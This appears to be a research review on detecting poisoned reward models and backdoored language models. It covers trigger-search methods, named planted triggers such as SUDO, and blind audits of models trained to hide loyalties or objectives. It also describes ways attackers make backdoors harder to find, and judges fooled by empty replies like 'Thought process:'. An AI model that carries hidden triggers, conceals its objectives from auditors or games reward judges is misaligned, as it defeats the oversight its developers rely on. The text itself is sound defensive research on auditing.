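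This left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for models 2 to 5, and 480 for model 1. With 62 tokens there are $62^5 \approx 9 \times 10^8$ five-token strings, which would take about 25 hours to test at the earlier rate of 10,000 a second. With 480 tokens there are $2.5 \times 10^{13}$, which would take 81 years. Chatbots are much slower to test because they have to generate answers, so TML used a random search instead, changing one token at a time and keeping each change that lowered the score. This search depends on partly correct strings having some effect. An attacker could try to prevent that effect with negative examples.

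Mitka used a similar comparison and some guesswork. For model 5, only the pieces "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and he filled in "Global" and "ing" because the organisers had said some triggers were readable English.

Cod, the third-placed team, used an evolutionary search, partly guided by gradients, to find strings that made harmful answers more likely. It did not compare embeddings. Its strings worked well on four models, but the one for model 5 had little effect. Only the two teams that compared embeddings scored below −2 on that model.

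### What the entrants knew

An auditor with a suspect reward model would know none of what the entrants knew about the backdoors. The entrants knew that every model had a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, and that the trigger was a single string of 5 to 15 tokens that worked at the end of any request. A month before the deadline, the organisers added that none of the triggers contained spaces.

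The entrants also had a clean reward model trained on the same preferences. An auditor who had such a model could use it in place of the suspect one.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor would not normally have four sibling models with different triggers. Reward models also have token embeddings, so an auditor could compare them with those of the public base model instead. But training might have moved the embedding of every token that is common in the preference data, including tokens unrelated to the attack, so a trigger like "How" would be hard to pick out. Developers can also train a model without changing its embeddings, which would leave no differences to find.

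The poisoning rate also matters. Rando and Tramèr needed only 0.5% poisoned data to compromise a reward model, one-fiftieth of the competition's rate. At that rate, trigger tokens would appear much less often and would probably move less. Rando and colleagues leave open whether the winning methods would work at lower rates.

### Scoring triggers by the reward gap

The entrants judged a string by the answers it produced. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, instead used the implicit reward, the score described earlier for chatbots trained by DPO. With π for the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the reward gap between a harmless response $y^+$ and a harmful one $y^-$ is

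$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, including any added string. Suppose training made the harmless response 20 times as likely and the harmful one a tenth as likely. The gap is then 3.0 − (−2.3) = 5.3. If, with a trigger in the prompt, the harmless response is a fifth as likely as under the reference model and the harmful one 8 times as likely, the gap is −1.6 − 2.1 = −3.7, and the implicit ranking has reversed.

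Xie and colleagues computed this gap for the five competition models, with the original Llama 2 as the reference. The gap was negative for about 20% of prompts without any added string and for nearly 99% with the model's own trigger. Triggers belonging to the other four models should have had no effect on the model under test, but they still raised the share to about 40% on average.

Xie and colleagues measured the 99% on harmful responses they had obtained by giving the chatbot its true trigger, so they tested whether the trigger favoured responses it had itself produced. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would need harmful responses from another source, and the figure could be lower on those.

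This test only scored known triggers. Xie and colleagues also used the gap to search for new strings, but on other chatbots, which had no known poisoning. With up to ten strings per request, the search got harmful answers to 94% and 98% of test requests from two versions of the chatbot Vicuna, but to only 11% from Meta's Llama 2 chatbot. These strings were jailbreaks, like those found by the gradient searches of Hughes and colleagues. The search also favoured readable text, so it would have penalised a trigger like SpyL4bb.

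### The search problem for a suspect reward model

A reward model needs no implicit reward, because the auditor can read its scores. Suppose the auditor has a set of prompts *p*, each with a bad response *b* that shows the suspected behaviour and a good response *g* that doesn't. The auditor wants the string *c* with the largest reward shift towards the bad responses. The part of the shift measured without *c* is the same for every candidate, so the search can ignore it:

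$$\max_c\; \operatorname{mean}\big[r(p+c,b) - r(p+c,g)\big]$$

A few extreme pairs can dominate this average. If one string produces differences of 20, −2, −2 and −2 on four pairs, its average is 3.5, although it makes the model prefer only one bad response. A string that produces a difference of 2 on every pair makes the model prefer all four, but its average is only 2. The auditor can avoid this problem by minimising

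$$\operatorname{mean}\big[-\log \sigma\big(r(p+c,b) - r(p+c,g)\big)\big]$$

which is 1.6 for the first string and 0.13 for the second. This is the standard training loss with the good and bad responses swapped. Training on the attacker's poisoned pairs lowered the same quantity by changing the weights while the trigger stayed fixed. The auditor now keeps the weights fixed and changes the string.

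In the competition, the reward model's gradients couldn't guide the search, because the chatbot had to write an answer to the string before the reward model could score it. When auditing a suspect reward model, the string goes directly into the text being scored, so GCG can use the model's gradients. Suppose the auditor runs 300 rounds with 256 candidate strings in each, and scores every candidate on 100 prompts with two responses each. That takes 15.4 million scores, or about 13 minutes at 20,000 a second, plus some time to compute the gradients.

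The auditor would probably also want to favour short strings, since triggers are usually short and a long string can disturb the model in more ways. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses a length score that falls from 1 for a single token to 0.5 at 20 tokens, and then quickly towards zero. Its search works without the true trigger but needs a test that detects the forbidden behaviour in the model's answers.

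For a reward model, the response pairs serve as that test. The auditor needs answers that comply with harmful requests paired with refusals to look for SUDO, and longer answers paired with shorter ones to look for the "How" attack. If the two responses in each pair don't differ in the feature the attacker chose, the trigger won't affect their ranking, and even a perfect search will miss the trigger.

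The pairs can also mislead an auditor about what a trigger does. Answers that comply with a request tend to be longer than refusals. If the attacker planted a trigger that makes the reward model favor longer answers, a search with these pairs might find it, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it was planted to favor harmful answers.

Ordinary preference data may not avoid the choice, because its pairs differ in many features at once and few may differ in the attacker's feature. If only one pair in 50 does, a trigger that shifts those pairs by 2.5 points shifts the average by at most 0.05, and a random order of responses would cancel most of that. Using absolute movements instead would again count harmless disturbances. Even random strings lowered the total score of the competition's chatbots on the validation requests from 12.6 to 4.2.

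The auditor has to run a separate search for each suspected behaviour. Twenty searches would take a little over four hours, which is practical, but they would cover only those 20 behaviours. It's also unclear how often they would succeed, because nobody seems to have published a test of this search on a deliberately poisoned reward model.

### A single score has no odd label out

Neural Cleanse looks for a label that an unusually small trigger can produce, but a reward model outputs a score that can take any value, so there are no labels to compare.

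In *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2024) faced this problem with image models that estimate where a person is looking or which way their head is turned. The attacker's target could be any direction, so they couldn't search for each one separately. Instead, they searched for a small change to the images that made the model give nearly the same output for all of them, whatever that output was. In their experiments, this worked much better than Neural Cleanse and three other classifier defences, all adapted to continuous outputs.

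Searching for strings that make a model's outputs alike works against attacks that force one fixed output, but a preference attack doesn't need to do that. Suppose a reward model's score differences on four pairs are −2, −1, 1 and 2. A trigger that reverses every ranking turns them into 2, 1, −1 and −2. Their variance is still 2.5, so the search would miss this trigger. SUDO is roughly this kind of trigger, since it also reverses rankings.

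An auditor could treat behaviours like labels and look for one that needs an unusually short string to reverse most of its pairs, but length would probably be the outlier in every model, poisoned or not, because some behaviours are easier to reverse than others. "Answer briefly" should make any good reward model prefer a short answer to a long one, while no innocent two-word phrase should make it prefer instructions for a crime to a refusal.

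### Strong strings in models with no known poisoning

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured how much an optimized string can raise the scores of process reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical solution instead of the whole answer. They took flawed solutions to eight competition problems and searched for tokens that would raise the average score, then tested the same tokens on eight new problems.

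| Model | Score without tokens | Best score with tokens | New problems, without | New problems, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.954 (100 tokens) | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.352 (50 tokens) | 0.320 | 0.389 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.437 (100 tokens) | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The smallest model therefore has an extremely strong natural trigger that also works on problems not used in the search. The optimized tokens were mostly connecting words, such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and formatting. An inversion method that flagged any model with a string this effective would raise a false alarm on this model.

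The large rise occurred in only one of the three models, and it took a long string. A single token raised the small Skywork model's score only from 0.237 to 0.289. A single embedding vector, which didn't have to match any real token, raised it substantially. An auditor who searches over vectors to save time may therefore find strong effects that no text could produce.

The Qwen result shows that an unsuccessful gradient search proves little, because the search can miss a serious weakness in the reward model. The search was supposed to raise the score but ended up lowering it. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's scoring rule, which gives a solution the score of its worst step. Yet when they trained a language model to maximise the same reward model's scores, it reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps by always writing "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This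 task was easier in one respect, because the language model didn't have to include a flawed solution.

Short natural triggers also exist. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied language models that compare an answer with a reference solution and reply YES or NO. They discovered that these judges can accept replies containing no answer when a training run collapsed and the model being trained began to write only empty openings such as "Solution". On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as correct 67% of the time and a lone colon 49% of the time. Llama-3-70B accepted them 73% and 77% of the time, respectively. GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" 29% of the time, and Claude 4 accepted it 0.5% of the time.

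Zhao and colleagues largely removed the weakness by retraining the judges on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 opening sentences from real solutions, with the opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. The retrained judges almost never accepted the empty replies on the first set of questions, but one still accepted a comma 5% of the time on another set. The test phrases weren't among the added examples, which suggests that the phrases worked for a shared reason, perhaps that each looks like the start of a solution.

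These results don't carry over directly to a search for prompt triggers, because a judge that outputs YES or NO doesn't compare two responses, and both studies put the strings in or next to the response being evaluated. In the reward shift, the candidate string is part of the prompt, so anything it adds equally to both scores cancels out and leaves the ranking unchanged. Natural triggers that reverse rankings are probably rarer than strings that inflate scores, but they can exist, since triggers from other models doubled the share of reversed rankings in the competition models.

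### Separating planted triggers from natural ones

One obvious way to tell a planted trigger from a jailbreak is by the size of its effect. In four of the five competition models, the planted trigger was stronger than anything the teams submitted. The strings Xie and colleagues found reversed the implicit ranking for nearly half the requests on most models and for none on the Llama 2 chatbot, while the planted triggers reversed it for nearly 99%. But the competition used an unusually high poisoning rate. At a rate of 0.5%, the trigger SUDO left 42.5% of pairs correctly ranked, and a trigger that weak would be hard to distinguish from a good jailbreak by its strength.

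Reese and colleagues write that inversion struggles even on classifiers when several triggers lead to the same target or when the attacker designs the trigger to look like harmless data. An attacker can easily do the latter in preference data by choosing an ordinary phrase as the trigger.

One possible filter removes tokens innocently connected with the behaviour. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) proposes using a general language model to estimate how likely each token makes the suspected response, and excluding tokens that score above a threshold. For a reward model, the auditor could exclude tokens that also produce a large reward shift in another model. As with the film-review classifier, a strict threshold may remove parts of the real trigger.

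An auditor could also use signals from inside the network. Hughes and colleagues designed their curvature test for this purpose but tried it only on text generators. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* applies a sparse autoencoder to reward models. This is a network that breaks the model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper uses these features to train a small classifier to recognise pairs whose ranking has been reversed. However, the classifier learns from examples of successful reversals, including ones made with the known trigger. An auditor doesn't have those examples. The method also treats paraphrases and planted triggers as versions of the same problem, so detecting a reversal would not show whether someone had planted its cause.

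With a clean reference model, the auditor can build the subtraction already described for lists of candidates into the search itself:

$$\max_c\; \big[S_{\text{suspect}}(c) - S_{\text{clean}}(c)\big]$$

Here too, the reference model has to be very similar to the suspect model. The two Skywork models came from the same developer, yet the best score was 0.954 on one and 0.352 on the other. If an auditor used the larger one as the reference for the smaller, the search would probably find a big difference even if neither model was poisoned.

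The optimization makes this worse because it finds whatever differences exist between the models. Among 10²² strings, some will affect any two separately trained models very differently. An auditor can check for this by also searching in the opposite direction, for strings that affect the clean model much more than the suspect. If their effects are equally strong, the difference found in the suspect is not evidence of poisoning. An auditor with several clean models could also compare them with one another to see how large the differences normally get.

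If the preference data is available, auditors could use it to determine whether a recovered string was planted. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a dataset of 42,000 pairs contains 210 with the trigger. If the string appears in about 200 pairs and the label favours the harmful answer in nearly all of them, an innocent explanation is hard to imagine. A natural trigger such as "Thought process:" might appear more often, but there's no reason for the labels on those pairs to be reversed.

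This check fails if the search returns a string that works but isn't the one the attacker used. It also fails for a trigger without fixed wording, such as the angry tone used by Dutta and colleagues, because the recovered sentence may never have appeared in the data. In the competition, the strongest string for model 4 shared no token with the planted trigger, ILoveAppleJuice, so searching the preference data for that string would have found nothing, even though a quarter of the data contained the trigger.

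## Blind audits that vary what the auditor knows

The competition teams knew that every trigger unlocked harmful answers, whereas in a blind audit, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and auditors try to find it without knowing what it is. Some experiments also vary how much the auditors know, to measure how much each piece of information helps. In the most detailed one, auditors did better when they knew whom the behaviour favours, but not when they knew only what activates it. In another, auditors noticed that something was wrong far more often than they could name the target. All these audits examined models that write text.

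### Five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger audited the chatbots described earlier, which encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician when a user's extreme views would help him. The main chatbots had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and each showed the behaviour in about 70% of the test conversations that met this condition.

The auditors tried five fixed techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
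- writing the start of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and letting the model continue;
- doing the same inside what looks like a private scratchpad;
- removing the chat format, so that the model simply continues a text about its secret loyalty;
- writing an opening message and letting the model write both sides of the conversation.

Each technique used ten prompts with three completions per prompt, for a total of 30 completions per technique and 150 for each model at each level of knowledge. A language model picked out apparent successes, and the researchers checked them by hand.

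| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activating condition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | The politician and the condition | 7 | 20 | 25 |

The experiment also covered a model trained without negative examples and three trained on more diluted poison. Across all seven models, audits at the first three levels had no successes in 3,150 completions. The best result at level 4 was 5 successes out of 30 (17%), from questioning the 7-billion-parameter model directly.

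These rates are per completion, so they understate how well the level 4 audits worked. An auditor who collected all 150 completions would have had at least five genuine successes from each of the three main models. Recognising these successes is harder, because models often invent a hidden loyalty when asked leading questions. Even with a description of the true loyalty, the automatic judge was right about only 71 of the 106 completions it flagged.

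The researchers could reject false confessions because they knew what they had planted, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The untrained versions of the three models scored zero at every level after the same check, but that score excludes any false confessions the auditor would have had to sort through.

### Untrained models that look loyal

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model holds conversations with the model under test and another scores the transcripts. They ran 20 conversations for each model at each level. At the first four levels, the trained models mostly scored close to the untrained ones.

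At level 5, Petri's instructions contained the whole target. It played angry supporters of the politician who were willing to take extreme action, and tried to get help that the model would normally refuse. The researchers read the transcripts and found loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest trained model, 50% with the middle one and 40% with the largest. But they found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model.

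That model has no planted loyalty and probably just goes along with extreme requests more often than a larger model would. Every user Petri played supported the same politician, so a model that helped the user also appeared to help the politician. The level 5 test therefore can't distinguish a loyal model from one that is bad at refusing.

Changing the politician helps to separate loyalty from weak refusals, because a model with weak refusals should help any politician's supporters. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. The true politician stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the fixed techniques, the true name produced apparent loyalty in 18% of 50 completions, and the other names in 4 to 8%. The confidence intervals overlap, so an auditor would want more completions before accusing anyone. When Petri knew the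 politician but not the condition, the true name didn't stand out.

Petri rarely activated the behaviour in the three models trained on diluted poison, even at level 5, where it had complete knowledge of the target. It succeeded in 3 of 20 conversations with one model and in none with the other two, although all three showed the behaviour in 55 to 65% of the test conversations written to activate it. Lamerton and Roger think this training produced an especially narrow behaviour. If so, an auditor could know the whole target and still fail to write a conversation close enough to the poisoned examples.

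### Looking in the training data

Monitoring the training data worked better and required no knowledge of the target. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 conversations at random from each diluted dataset and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate, from 1 to 5, how concerning each would be as training data. The prompt didn't mention loyalties or politicians.

| Share of data poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
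|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

In their view, one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. But two harmless conversations also received the top rating in each sample, so a clean dataset would probably produce about two per hundred as well. At the lowest poisoning rate, the auditor would see three flagged conversations instead of two, which is no evidence of an attack. The content of the flagged conversations would be more informative than their number, because an auditor who had the monitor rate the whole dataset and then read what it flagged would probably notice the same politician coming up repeatedly.

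This monitor could find the poison because the conversations encouraged violence. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made poisoned data with nothing alarming in it. They instructed a language model to love an entity, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary prompts. They then removed every answer in which a word list or another language model detected a reference to the entity. One of the remaining answers explains an API as "A software intermediary." Models trained on such answers still came to favour the entity.

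In the main tests, a filter that knew the entity and the method caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. Without targeted filtering, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in reply to 80% of questions such as "Name your favourite [category]". Removing the answers the filter caught reduced this only to 64%, and having another model rewrite every answer reduced it only to 60%.

It isn't clear that this attack would work on a reward model. Draganov and colleagues trained on example answers, not preference pairs, and every answer in their main datasets was poisoned. They also found that the effect depended on the *percentage* of poisoned answers, which would be a problem for an attacker who controls only a small part of a large preference dataset.

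### Noticing a problem and naming the target

Draganov and colleagues also audited the trained models. Some favoured Reagan, while others had a conditional version of the attack and favoured Catholicism when Reagan was mentioned. The auditors asked questions such as "What's your favorite thing?" and "Who or what is your loyalty towards?" GPT-5 then judged whether something seemed wrong and explained why. Its instructions listed possible problems, including favouritism and secret loyalties, but didn't name the entity.

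The table shows the share of audits in which GPT-5 flagged something as suspicious, and the share in which its explanation mentioned Reagan or, for the conditional attack, either Reagan or Catholicism.

| Model | Plain attack: something off | Plain attack: entity named | Conditional attack: something off | Conditional attack: entity named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
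| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 30% | 80% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma 3 | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

For the plain attack, the auditors always noticed a problem but named Reagan in less than half of the audits, even on the model where they did best. On two of the four models they never named him. They usually missed the conditional attack, presumably because the questions didn't contain the trigger. But on Gemma they thought something was wrong in 80% of the audits, though they never identified a backdoor or named either entity.

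An auditor can't rely on the first column alone, because the unpoisoned model also failed 30% of the time. If one model in 100 were poisoned, this test would flag it together with about 30 clean ones. GPT-4.1 and OLMo also had no unpoisoned control, so their 100% results could reflect how those models normally answer. The conditional results make that less likely, because the same models trained on similarly short answers looked suspicious in at most 20% of audits.

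Petri did worse than the direct questions. Even with instructions to look for favouritism towards people, countries or ideologies, it gave three of the four models with the plain attack 1.0 or 1.1 out of 10 for unusually positive sentiment, compared with 1.0 for the control. The fourth model, Gemma, scored 2.2.

### Auditors who succeed without knowing the behaviour

Despite these poor results, auditors may not always need to know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model without knowing its behaviour and then made ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

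With only a chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The most useful extra tool, in which a second language model wrote many varied text openings for the suspect model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal state did worse. One that pushed this state towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then reported faults they didn't have.

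Models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. The models that were hardest to audit had learned from examples and then gone through the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Across all tools, the investigator found the behaviour in 22.2% of audits of these models. Poisoned preference data also consists of examples, so 22.2% is probably the more relevant figure for this kind of attack.

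Many of the 14 behaviours were also fairly visible. The chat-only investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. A better parallel to a hidden trigger is a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and treats everyone else normally. The chat-only investigator rarely discovered this, but an investigator with a tool that made the model write users' messages succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the condition.

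Sheshadri and colleagues measured identification but not detection. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the investigator's task was to say what it was, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate for clean models. An investigator with ten guesses could also get nine wrong and still succeed.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, earning a high score in ways the developers didn't intend, and to conceal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams of human auditors found it. Lamerton and Roger report that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while direct questioning never did under realistic conditions. The teams were auditing a language model that pursued rewards, not a reward model.

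### Must the auditor know the objective?

In their blog post, Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attack objective. A good backdoor, in their sense, preserves the model's abilities and its reasonable behaviour. Their first reason is that every model has countless harmless conditional behaviours, like the "Respond Spanish:" example, so a search for any conditional behaviour would probably produce many false positives. Their second is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

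The argument about harmless behaviours shows that an auditor needs some way to tell harmless behaviours from harmful ones, which requires less than knowing the objective. The data monitor picked out conversations encouraging violence using only a general idea of what is concerning. A general idea doesn't help much with a planted preference for one company's products, because every reward model scores some companies higher than others and praise for a soft drink doesn't look dangerous.

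The argument about traces is true almost by definition, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, it matters whether attackers can build backdoors that leave no trace, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hughes and colleagues say it was easy to tell that something about their poisoned models was "weird" but hard to recover the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues also tried to build less visible backdoors by penalising any change in the model's internal state and output on inputs without the trigger. This worked fairly well for backdoors that gave answers a negative tone. They report in the full paper that the trigger succeeded 68% of the time on average, and that the tone appeared in only about 3% of answers without the trigger. That average excludes Llama-3.1-8B, which the extra training ruined. For backdoors that made the model answer harmful requests, the trigger succeeded only about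 9% of the time, compared with 39% for similar models without the penalty. An attacker may therefore be able to hide some behaviours much better than others.

The claim is too strong if taken literally. The investigator in *AuditBench* didn't know the behaviour and still found the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, which is conditional and not obviously harmful. The level 5 audits of the diluted models showed that knowing the objective isn't sufficient either. The secret-loyalty experiment doesn't test the claim exactly, because none of its five levels told the auditor the behaviour but not the politician or the condition.

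The claim holds up better when auditors must name a narrow target than when they only need to notice a problem. Without the politician's name, the fixed techniques never revealed the loyalty, and Draganov and colleagues' auditors never named either entity in the conditional attack. Noticing a problem is easier, but it is useful only if clean models rarely look suspicious.

### What carries over to a reward model

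No one seems to have published a blind audit of a deliberately poisoned reward model. It would be fairly easy to set one up, because researchers could plant different targets in copies of one reward model, mix them with clean copies, and give auditors the scores, then the weights, then the preference data. Until someone does this, the evidence has to come from text generators, and some of it applies to reward models better than the rest.

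Most of the elicitation techniques don't transfer to reward models, because an auditor can't question a reward model, start its answer or let it write the user's messages. The nearest substitute is to write the possible answers and score them. For an entity preference without a trigger, the auditor could score a million names as answers to "Who do you admire most?", which takes 50 seconds at 20,000 scores a second. This covers far more names than a chatbot would ever produce when questioned. But an attacker who rewarded praise in full-length answers may not have changed the scores of single names, and nobody has tested whether the preference carries over to them.

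The finding that knowing the politician's name mattered more than knowing the condition may well carry over to reward models, because the auditor has to supply the responses. An auditor who knows only the condition can write the right prompts but not the responses that the attacker rewarded. One who knows only the entity can at least write responses that favour it and vary the prompts, but would still need to find prompts that meet the condition, without any verbal hint from the reward model.

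Auditors can also compare the true politician with others when testing reward models, and this should work better than it did on the chatbots. The chatbots' answers varied from one sample to the next, so confidence intervals overlapped even with 50 completions per name. Reward scores have almost no such noise, and an auditor can reuse the same prompts and responses with only the name changed. The comparison would also help auditors avoid mistaking a general bias for a targeted one, a risk that the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model illustrates. A reward model that favours compliance with extremists in general would do so for every politician.

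Monitoring the data is possible wherever the preference pairs are still available, but the monitor would have to judge the labels. In Lamerton and Roger's data, the poisoned text itself was alarming. Preference data normally contains harmful text, so the evidence of poisoning is in which answer is labeled as better. Ordinary labels are also noisy. The unpoisoned reward model in the SUDO experiments disagreed with about 27% of the test labels. If a monitor disagreed equally often, a sample of 1,000 pairs with 0.5% poisoning would contain about five poisoned pairs among some 270 ordinary disagreements. A shared word such as SUDO could still reveal those five, but a shared topic or tone would be much easier to miss.

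Auditors could also use any of the techniques above to examine a chatbot trained with the suspect reward model. If it showed a planted behaviour that was absent from a chatbot trained from the same starting point with a different reward model, that would be good evidence that the suspect reward model was poisoned. Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence that the reward model was clean, because at low poisoning rates the SUDO backdoor took hold in the reward model but not in the chatbot.

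## Guarantees over a stated set of targets

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if the auditor knows which targets it would have found. A coverage guarantee names a set of targets and proves that the audit will find any target in that set, or will miss it with at most a known probability. Researchers have proved three kinds of guarantee relevant to poisoning. Testing on a random sample puts an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves on inputs drawn the same way. A complete check rules out every trigger in a restricted family, such as all single tokens. Training many small models instead of one limits the effect of a few poisoned examples, whatever the attacker's target. None of these rules out an arbitrary phrase or topic as the trigger in a full-size reward model trained in the usual way.

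### What zero failures prove

The earlier formula for the chance of a hit also works in reverse. If a model fails on a share *q* of all inputs from some source, *n* independent tests all pass with probability $(1-q)^n$. If that probability is below 5%, an auditor who saw no failures can reject *q* as too high. The largest failure rate that the auditor can't reject is

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

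| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 593 | 0.50% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used the bound to audit a reward for search agents, which are language models that look up sources and cite them. The reward is a hand-written formula that adds points for correct answers and supported citations and subtracts points for breaking rules. They took saved runs, edited each one so that it broke a rule, and counted the edit as a successful attack if the score didn't fall. One edit replaced a citation with a real passage that the agent had never retrieved. Under the original formula, the best of up to eight such replacements succeeded for 6.66% of 593 questions. With a stronger penalty for such citations, the edit succeeded for none of the questions, so the upper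 bound is 0.50%. They counted questions instead of runs because two runs on the same question aren't independent.

The 0.50% applies only to questions from the same source and to edits made in the same way. Liu and colleagues also tried a different method of choosing the replacement passage. Under the original formula, the attack succeeded for 4.38% of questions with one passage per question, and for about three times as many of the same questions (13.74%) with the best of 16. The stronger penalty still held in this test, but Liu and colleagues say that their result doesn't certify arbitrary future runs.

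A planted trigger is an extreme case of this problem. If a reward model with the SUDO backdoor passed 593 tests on ordinary prompts, the 0.50% bound would be correct for ordinary prompts, because hardly any of them contain SUDO, but it would not apply to prompts from an attacker, who can put SUDO in every one.

Testing random strings can rule out only a backdoor that responds to a large share of them. If 3 million random five-token strings all turn out harmless, the auditor can conclude that at most about one string in a million activates the backdoor. But there are 3.4 × 10²² five-token strings, so up to about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ of them could still be triggers.

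A learned reward model would also rarely pass all 593 tests. The unpoisoned model in the SUDO experiments misranked about 27% of ordinary test pairs. An auditor would therefore need to define failure more narrowly, such as scoring instructions for a crime at least two points above a refusal. A few failures would still allow a weaker bound. For example, three failures in 593 tests would give an upper limit of about 1.3%.

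### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some methods estimate probabilities far below what random sampling can measure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on small language models with one to four layers. The methods estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token when given random inputs, such as strings of English words. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which Wu and Hilton established with 4.3 billion runs per model and type of input. Each method could use only 65,536 runs.

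The methods that did best use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution *q*, in which the rare output is much more common, and then correct for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Here *p* is the original distribution, *M*(*x*) is the model's output and *t* is the rare token. Suppose the inputs that produce *t* make up a billionth of *p* but a tenth of *q*. Each of them is then 100 million times more common in *q* than in *p*, so each hit counts as 10⁻⁸. A tenth of the samples are hits, so the estimate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁸, or one in a billion, which is the correct probability under *p*.

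To construct such a *q*, the auditor has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which auditors of poisoned models already have trouble doing. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the same methods and found that they often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because the search had found no input that produced them. An auditor could easily mistake that zero for evidence that the model isn't poisoned.

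The alternative is to extrapolate from the model's internal state without finding any such input. Wu and Hilton split the internal state for each input into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs gave 4.3 billion artificial states. This method treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be, and Parulekar and Liu found that it overestimated the rarest probabilities. Their own method breaks the rare event into a series of thresholds. If a tenth of the states that reach each threshold pass it, the probability of passing nine is one in a billion. On average, this method's estimates were closer to the truth, but some were far too low because its statistical model of the internal states was wrong at the extremes.

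These estimates have an unknown error, so they aren't guarantees. Wu and Hilton also adjusted their methods' outputs to fit the true probabilities before scoring them, and an auditor wouldn't know those probabilities. Neither study tested events as rare as hitting a trigger by chance. A uniformly random five-token string matches one particular trigger with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²³, which is 30 trillion times smaller than the probability of the rarest event in either study.

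Even a perfect estimate of how likely a behaviour is would not rule out a backdoor. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a kind of scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating hashes as random. If a backdoor opened only when the input had one particular hash, the auditor would correctly estimate a probability of almost zero, but the attacker, who knows the input, could open it every time. Proofs that some implanted behaviour cannot be found also draw on cryptography.

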